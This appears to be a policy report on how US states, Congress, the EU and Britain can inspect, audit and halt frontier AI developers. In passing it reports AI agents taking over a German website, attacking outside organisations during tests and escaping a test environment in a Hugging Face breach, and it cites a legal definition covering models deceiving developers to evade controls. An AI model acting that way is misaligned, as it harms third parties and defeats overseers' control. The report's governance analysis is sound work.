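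On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. By contrast, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December for one consistent standard across all 50 states.

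The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say Obernolte had not accepted the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him. None of the changes they describe concerns emergency orders, so the gap in court review may well remain.

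Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on it. His co-sponsor Moran now helps lead a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members, which plans to write and promote bills, so the idea still has a Republican advocate. No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

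Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill there, and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A new law would therefore need at least four Republican senators and President Trump's consent, or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override his veto.

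## State laws and inspection by private bodies

While Congress debated its bills, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. These laws leave any inspection to private bodies, much as the United States leaves most policing of stockbrokers to FINRA.

### What each state can demand

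California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Venable, *State AI laws continue evolving in 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2025), but the governor wanted changes before it took effect. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes the three as apparently coordinated. California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026.

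| Law | Main demands | Who enforces it | Penalties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Attorney general, in court; an office of the financial regulator for disclosure statements | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures | In force from 1 January 2027 |
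| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory for developers; sets criteria for approved verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Loss of approval | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
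| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

The first three laws all rely on a safety framework like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The developer writes the framework, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. According to the findings at the start of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law makes those promises binding, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this approach, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

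Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. But New York's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI would probably not have had to report that its agents had taken over a German website, because nobody was hurt. California uses almost the same definition.

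Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials enter a developer's offices or remove an officer, and published summaries of the Illinois law mention no such power. An attorney general can usually subpoena records under general state law after starting an investigation, but starting one requires some reason to look, which will often have to come from the developer's own reports. The fines are also small. Even a $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that just meets New York's $500 million threshold.

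### New York's office inside its financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act puts its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the banks and insurers that the state licenses. Every three months, large developers must normally send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They also pay the office's running costs, much as banks pay for their own supervision.

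A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement differs from a licence because the Act gives the office no stated power to refuse a statement or withdraw permission. If a developer files nothing or gives false information, the office can fine it after a hearing. The statement must identify the company's main owners and three contacts, but it need not say which officer is responsible for safety, so it would help an investigator much less than a British bank's statements of responsibilities.

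Section 41 of New York's Banking Law allows the superintendent who heads the Department of Financial Services to remove an officer or director of a bank or certain related companies. The superintendent may do so after a hearing, if the person has broken the law or continued unsafe practices despite a warning. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and does not incorporate that power, so the department cannot use section 41 to remove an AI developer's chief executive.

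Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. The Act lets the office add requirements to report or publish information, so the office could ask for reports on incidents that the definition doesn't cover. But the Act mentions no rules on access to premises or on who may run a developer.

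The legislature's original bill would have gone further by forbidding developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended text does not include the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two states' laws now have largely the same scope.

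A court might still ban an officer under older law. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop persistent fraud or illegality by a business. New York relied on it, along with antitrust law, when it joined the Federal Trade Commission and six other states in suing Martin Shkreli, a drug-company executive who had kept cheaper versions of a medicine off the market. In 2022 a federal judge banned him from the pharmaceutical industry for life. The RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place, so New York could seek a similar ban against an AI executive who repeatedly misled the state. The Shkreli case took two years to reach judgment, so a suit like this would be too slow for an emergency.

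### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that from 2028 large developers must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from trusting what companies report to checking it.

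A compliance audit can show that a developer broke its own framework but may not show that the framework was too weak, so the federal FRONTIER Act would have a separate licensed verifier assess whether the framework is adequate. The bill would also limit state laws, which could stop the Illinois audits before they start. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that such limits would have lasted three years under the longer draft behind the bill.

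California has done the reverse of Illinois by regulating auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the Government Operations Agency to approve "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency must also plan how to suspend or drop a verifier for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says the bill carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel.

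Developers have only a modest reason to hire one of these verifiers. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that meets California's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Under an earlier draft, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping this presumption was probably wise, because a developer could have chosen the most lenient certifier and then used the certificate as a defence.

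AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts certain AI audits in California to register with the state from 2029. The state agency can investigate complaints and strike off auditors who break the rules. Because unregistered auditors may not sell these audits, striking off works much like a prohibition order. This power will cover auditors who check a developer's safety controls, but no California AI law lets an agency bar a developer's officer for lying to an auditor.

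### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

States use private auditors partly because they cannot afford to employ the experts. Thomas estimates that a highly skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than a state can usually pay. An outside firm can spread that cost across several developers. British financial regulators order reports from outside experts for a similar reason. Private auditors also let legislators require more than self-reporting without creating a large new agency.

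The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. SB 813 forbids a verifier to accept a fee that depends on its findings, but lets the company it assesses pay it at market rates. A verifier will still know that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one client could take away a large part of its income.

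Good evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired the private auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the real level. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half of the plants, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

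The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. An AI audit is also harder to recheck than a smoke measurement, because it often rests on judgement. But Illinois could easily collect the fees in a central fund and assign each developer an auditor at random, and developers would pay about the same as they would otherwise.

The prospect of a job can influence an auditor too. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company only while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore start job talks with a developer the day after signing a favourable report on it. A 12-month ban does not seem excessive for someone who has just judged whether a model is safe, although a long ban might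 leave too few auditors in a field with few qualified people.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 should see more than an annual auditor. An auditor mostly looks back over a year's records, while an evaluator with access like an employee's can watch a decision being made and ask why. The evaluators would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, except that the inspectors have a legal right to enter the plant. The evaluators would depend on the developer's invitation, so a developer could end their access just when they had found something embarrassing.

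We had found no public account of either company's evaluators at work by early December. The promise will be hard to judge until the companies say who selects and pays the evaluators, and whether evaluators may take a concern to the government without permission. Dario Amodei's November principles would give evaluators a role in legislation, and that legislation could settle these points.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to punish a company that ignores its auditor.

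State law could make some promises of third-party inspection enforceable. New York requires a developer's safety framework to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer does not follow its framework. If Anthropic included its embedded evaluators in its framework, denying them access could break the law. Anthropic could amend the framework to remove the evaluators, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

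### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees more than 600,000 American brokers. Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join FINRA. Like brokers, the people who manage these firms' securities business generally have to register with it, so FINRA can act against executives too.

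FINRA's main tool for investigation is Rule 8210. Staff can require a firm or anyone registered with FINRA to hand over documents, answer questions in writing or testify under oath, and can inspect and copy the firm's books. FINRA does not need a court's approval. As a private body it cannot hold anyone in contempt, but it can shut them out of the industry. If someone ignores a request, FINRA can give 21 days' notice of a suspension, which the person can delay by asking for a hearing. If the suspension takes effect and the person has not asked to end it within three months of the notice, FINRA bars them automatically.

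Courts have generally not let brokers invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to refuse FINRA's questions, because that right restrains the government and FINRA is private. A similar private body for AI developers might get answers from officers who would stay silent before a federal agency. But if it questioned them for prosecutors, courts might treat it as part of the government.

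In an ordinary case, a FINRA official and two people from the industry usually hear the evidence. They can fine, suspend or bar a broker for breaking FINRA's rules, and they need not find the dishonesty or wilful disregard that bank regulators must prove. An appeal to FINRA's own appeals council normally delays the penalty. The broker can then ask the SEC to review the case and, after that, a federal court of appeals. A bar normally stays in force during the SEC's review, but the SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty it finds excessive.

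The Alpine Securities case exposed a weakness in this arrangement. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a Utah brokerage, for misusing customers' money and securities. Alpine appealed within FINRA and would have stayed open during the appeal. FINRA then accused it of defying an order to stop the misconduct and started a faster case, in which it could have expelled the firm immediately.

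The appeals court blocked that expulsion in November 2024 because it could have destroyed Alpine before the SEC reviewed the case. FINRA could continue its hearing and still expel the firm if Alpine missed the deadline to ask for a review. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025. A barred individual could make a similar argument, since a career can also end before the SEC reviews the case.

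### Proposals for an AI version

Under Demis Hassabis's plan, published in July 2026, developers would at first voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and openly published models but exempt start-ups and academic systems, according to TechCentral. In June, Google had proposed a similar body, which it called a FARO. Thomas, citing Bloomberg, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped develop a plan for a regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing that plan in July.

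As reported, none of the three proposals includes a power like FINRA's to bar people. They focus on testing models, and Thomas finds that enforcement is their least developed part because they do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that failed. Under his own design, inspectors would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A developer that lost its appeals to the board and the government supervisor could go to federal court.

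Thomas comes closest to a power over individuals when he suggests that the safety officers who approve a developer's tests could need a licence. If the body could withdraw the licence, it could stop someone from doing that job. But a safety officer could then lose their profession for approving a bad test, while the power would not cover a chief executive who pressed them to approve it. FINRA avoids this problem by requiring executives to register, and an equivalent body for AI could require the same of the officers who decide on training and release.

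The usual objection to such a body is that the industry would capture it. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that critics fear the rules would favor the largest developers, which have the lawyers and security teams for a heavy certification process, and keep smaller rivals out. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to be acting. He also thinks that standards work only when breaking them carries a real penalty.

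Exempting start-ups, as Hassabis proposes, would address part of the first worry. Thomas would instead apply the rules to any start-up that trains a large enough model, but let it vote on them. Independent members would outnumber industry members on his board by two or three, much as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. The earlier proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, gave every member company a seat. Thomas would have the companies elect a smaller number of representatives, which would make it harder for one firm to push through a rule that favors it.

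But Thomas would also require a majority of the industry's representatives to approve each new independent member. He wants independent members whom companies respect, but the requirement would let companies reject anyone likely to be strict. Giving the government supervisor the final choice would reduce that risk, though it would bring back the political influence he is trying to avoid.

Thomas also expects rivals to want each other inspected, since any given rule burdens some of them more than others. That seems plausible for a rule that only some companies already follow, but less so for one that would delay every company's next model, because they would all gain from keeping it weak. FINRA can expel one of its thousands of brokerages without losing much of its funding or membership, whereas an AI version might have fewer than ten members. Thomas's plan to fund the body through a charge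 on computing power would make it less dependent on any one developer's money. If the body failed to enforce the rules, the supervisor could still do so itself.

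## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has given the job of inspecting AI developers to the European Commission, its executive, whereas most American plans rely on private auditors. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and restrict their sale in Europe, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can do all of this without a court's permission. But it has no stated power to enter a developer's offices to examine a model, and it cannot remove or fine an officer.

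The AI Act dates from 2024 and covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). All these developers have copyright duties and must describe their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

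### From a request to a fine

If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that it tested a popular model thoroughly for dangerous hacking skills, it can start with informal talks, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue". It can then request information using the European Commission's powers under Article 91. The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline. The company's lawyers may answer, but the company is responsible for any errors. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission has to ask a judge to enforce its demands.

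If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The article mentions access to source code and access through programming interfaces, which let other software use a model.

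The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedural rules, goes further by letting the Commission request the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the evaluators' activity. This prevents the developer from learning the tests and preparing the model for them, but it also removes a record that would help if someone stole the evaluators' access, so the Commission should at least keep its own log.

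The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they had with the developer, or with a rival, during at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one, which avoids the main weakness of the American audit laws.

The evaluation might show that the model is much better at hacking than the developer claimed. If this raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, *Article 93* of the Act lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk and, where "necessary and appropriate", to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. If the developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

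Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product-safety law, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. An authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to reply before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible.

To impose a fine, the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the evidence unredacted. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual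 turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, hundreds of times the largest fine under New York's RAISE Act.

The courts become involved only if the developer sues after the Commission has made its decision. The developer has about two months to bring a case in the General Court, the lower of the Union's two main courts, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can review an order to withdraw a model only to decide whether it was lawful, and the order stays in force in the meantime unless they suspend it. The Commission thus investigates, decides and punishes, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does with American bankers.

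### Halting a model in an emergency

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission block a model before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach but has not yet been fully examined.

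Unlike the AI Act, the American FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model without finding any breach. This may matter little in practice, because a developer that sells a very dangerous model has probably failed in its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risk. The laws differ more on time limits, since a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days at most, while the AI Act sets no expiry date. A developer can at least ask the General Court to suspend a European order straight away.

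This emergency power may be open to challenge. None of the articles described above mentions interim measures, and the Commission created the power in a regulation that was supposed to settle "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A developer could argue that taking a product off the market is much more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only lets it act sooner. The EU's legislators could remove the doubt by putting the power in the Act itself, with a time limit.

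### What the Commission has done so far

Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said once their powers applied, officials would make sure they got access to Mythos if they needed it.

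The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had already reported them on the 26th. One set covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

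OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. The two companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but officials found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

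Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, better questions will not be enough, and someone would have to look through the raw logs, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed.

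Some news reports called the requests an investigation, but The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a step before any formal investigation. No evaluation, order or fine under these powers was publicly known by early December.

The Commission may not have authority over the incidents that worry it most. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that lawyers dispute whether it covers what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

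It would be sensible for the Act to cover dangerous models during testing, but its text does not clearly do so. A model that breaks out of a test before release has not been sold or offered to anyone. The Commission has a stronger case if the same model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe, because the developer then had a continuing duty to manage its risks. Amending the Act to cover testing explicitly would be safer.

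Staffing also limits the AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. They have to cover every developer, whereas the Federal Reserve has assigned up to 20 people to a single banking group. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to pay for, and that occasional checks will miss much of what agents do.

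### Powers the Union has in other fields

The Union's institutions have much stronger powers over other industries.

| Field | Enter business premises | Question staff there | Remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Very large online platforms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large banks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certain AI systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| General-purpose AI models | No stated power | No stated power | No |

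In competition cases, Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets Commission officials inspect a company's offices without warning. They can copy records, seal rooms and ask any employee to explain a document. If the company refuses to let them in, national police can help, though some countries require a judge's approval. The judge checks that the force is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Officials always need a judge's approval before they search a director's home.

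The Court of Justice ruled on these powers in 2015, after the Commission had inspected the German railway company Deutsche Bahn three times. It held that the Commission did not need a warrant, because the company could obtain a full review in court afterwards. But it annulled the second and third inspections because officials had been told about a separate complaint against the company before the first inspection, and had then found documents about it while supposedly looking for something else. Later court review can therefore be an effective check, although it comes too late to keep inspectors out.

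Article 69 of the Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Commission inspectors can also demand an explanation of a platform's algorithms and of how it handles data. This power would be well suited to inspecting AI developers, since an engineer's explanation may be more useful than a large volume of records.

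In July 2026 the Union extended inspections to AI, but only in part. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, built on a model. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in a draft of the law to those in competition law. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems that developers build on their own models, and those inside the largest platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border control.

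Officials could enter a developer's European office to examine its chatbot, but not the model that produces the chatbot's answers. They could probably ask about the model to the extent that it explained the chatbot's behaviour. If they used the chatbot as an excuse to investigate training or internal tests, the developer could rely on the Deutsche Bahn judgment to object. There is no obvious reason for this gap, since the most serious risks usually come from the model.

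### How the European Central Bank removes directors

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Article 16 of Regulation 1024/2013 lets it remove a member of a bank's management body "at any time" if that person does not meet the legal requirements for the job, which include good repute, enough knowledge and experience, and enough time for the work. Unlike American regulators, the ECB does not have to prove dishonesty or wilful disregard before it removes a banker. It makes the decision itself, normally after hearing the person, and the courts can review it later.

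We found no court ruling on the removal of an individual director under this article. But the ECB has had to defend a similar judgement about a bank's owner in court. In October 2016 it refused to let Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, hold a large stake in Banca Mediolanum through his company Fininvest, because a conviction for tax fraud had damaged his reputation. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2022, but the Court of Justice annulled it in September 2024, more than a year after Berlusconi died.

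The Court of Justice found that the ECB could only review a new acquisition, and that Berlusconi had already owned his stake before a reorganisation of the group changed how he held it. It did not find that he was fit to own the stake. An AI regulator should expect courts to read its powers just as closely, particularly if it tries to limit the votes of a controlling shareholder such as Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg.

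The AI Act contains no power like the ECB's to remove officers. Article 91 requires the people who legally represent a company to supply the information the Commission requests, so an officer may have to sign the reply. But if the reply is false, Article 101 lets the Commission fine only the company.

### National inspectors and Ireland's Bill

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems. Under EU product-safety law, each country must give its authorities the power to make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. Countries can decide whether an inspector must first get a court's approval.

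Ireland is a useful example because several American developers have their main European offices in Dublin. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, describes a 139-section bill that the government published in June. The bill would set up an AI Office of Ireland to coordinate the work, but existing regulators would supervise the industries they already know. These regulators could investigate and seek fines, with independent adjudicators and the courts as a check. The bill would also create criminal offences.

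Irish regulatory laws usually let an authorised officer enter business premises at any reasonable time, but require consent or a judge's warrant to enter a home. They also usually make a director or manager guilty of a company's offence if he consented to it, or if it resulted from his wilful neglect. If the AI bill follows this pattern, a manager who told staff to obstruct an inspector could face prosecution himself.

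An AI officer convicted in Ireland could also lose his position. Irish company law normally disqualifies someone from acting as a director for five years if a jury convicts them of a serious offence in relation to a company. This is the closest equivalent to a prohibition order that he might face there, but it would depend on a criminal trial and would not stop him from running a company in California. Irish inspectors also could not use the bill to examine a frontier model, because that is the Commission's job.

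### Developers outside Europe

Most leading developers train their models in the United States, where their engineers and executives also work. The Commission cannot send inspectors there without American consent. Even if the Act gave it full powers to inspect models, officials visiting the developers' Dublin offices might find mostly sales staff and lawyers.

Article 54 of the Act requires developers outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative inside it, with an exception for some open models. The representative may be a specialist firm or one of the developer's subsidiaries. It must check that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keep a copy for ten years after the model's release, and answer the AI Office's requests. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

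A representative can therefore supply documents and an address for letters, and its resignation would be a useful warning. It cannot bring an engineer to Brussels or produce logs the developer never gave it. The Commission also cannot fine it under Article 101 for the developer's failures.

A European subsidiary may be more useful to the Commission. In April 2024, Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. The subsidiaries said they could not hand over the emails without breaking Chinese law. The president of the General Court refused to suspend the demand, finding that the Commission could in principle ask for records held abroad. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that keeping logs in California would not by itself put them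 out of the Commission's reach.

Remote access solves part of the problem, since the Commission can test a model in California from Brussels. The Commission would still depend on the developer to connect it to the right version of the model, without hidden restrictions. The implementing regulation forbids restrictions that would seriously impede an evaluation, but officials may find it hard to tell whether a developer has complied.

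If a developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it and restrict its sales in the EU, a market of several hundred million people. That threat should work against a company with many European customers, but it would do little against a developer whose strongest model is available only to American clients, as Mythos 5 was after the June halt, or only to its own researchers, like the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face breach.

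## Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

British officials, like those in Brussels, want to oversee AI models that come mostly from American companies. They are using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government wrote to protect essential services such as energy and health care from hackers. Ministers resisted adding AI rules to the bill for most of 2026. In October they tabled a clause that one critic thinks would apply to developers worldwide and another thinks would cover very little.

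The Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends these duties to data centres and to companies that run other firms' technology. Regulators could also designate a business as a "critical supplier" if its failure could disrupt an essential service. This category matters most for AI because it could include AI developers even though the Bill does not name them.

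### How ministers changed their position

In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative frontbencher, proposed that a company reporting a cyber incident should say whether an AI system had failed in a new way, even if the company had caught the failure in time (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, 2026). Ministers preferred a narrow Bill that concentrated on services whose failure would immediately threaten life, according to the ministerial speech in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, said that Britain should regulate the vast majority of AI "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*), an approach that puts most of the burden on users.

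Peers complained in July that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). The Hugging Face breach then gave them a concrete example. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack. He promised to legislate wherever necessary and told developers not to release systems they could not control.

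Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* that the government had announced no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said it was only considering incident reporting, which might apply to the victims of an attack but not to the companies whose models caused it. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October.

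### The proposal to shut down data centres

Some MPs had wanted to go much further. In May Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to create "last-resort" powers to shut down AI systems, with support from Control AI, a campaign group. Its eleven other sponsors were Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs and one independent. The government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

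*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have let ministers write regulations allowing the secretary of state to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that AI had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the American shutdown bill, it set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

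The secretary of state would not have needed a court's approval before making an order, but would have had to give Parliament the reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate, although a debate cannot cancel an order. Under many emergency powers, the reasons go on record much later.

The amendment would have covered fewer systems than its supporters suggested. It would have applied only to emergencies involving a system available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, said it would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but a model that only its developer's researchers could use would not have qualified, however dangerous it was. The unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face breach would have been excluded for the same reason.

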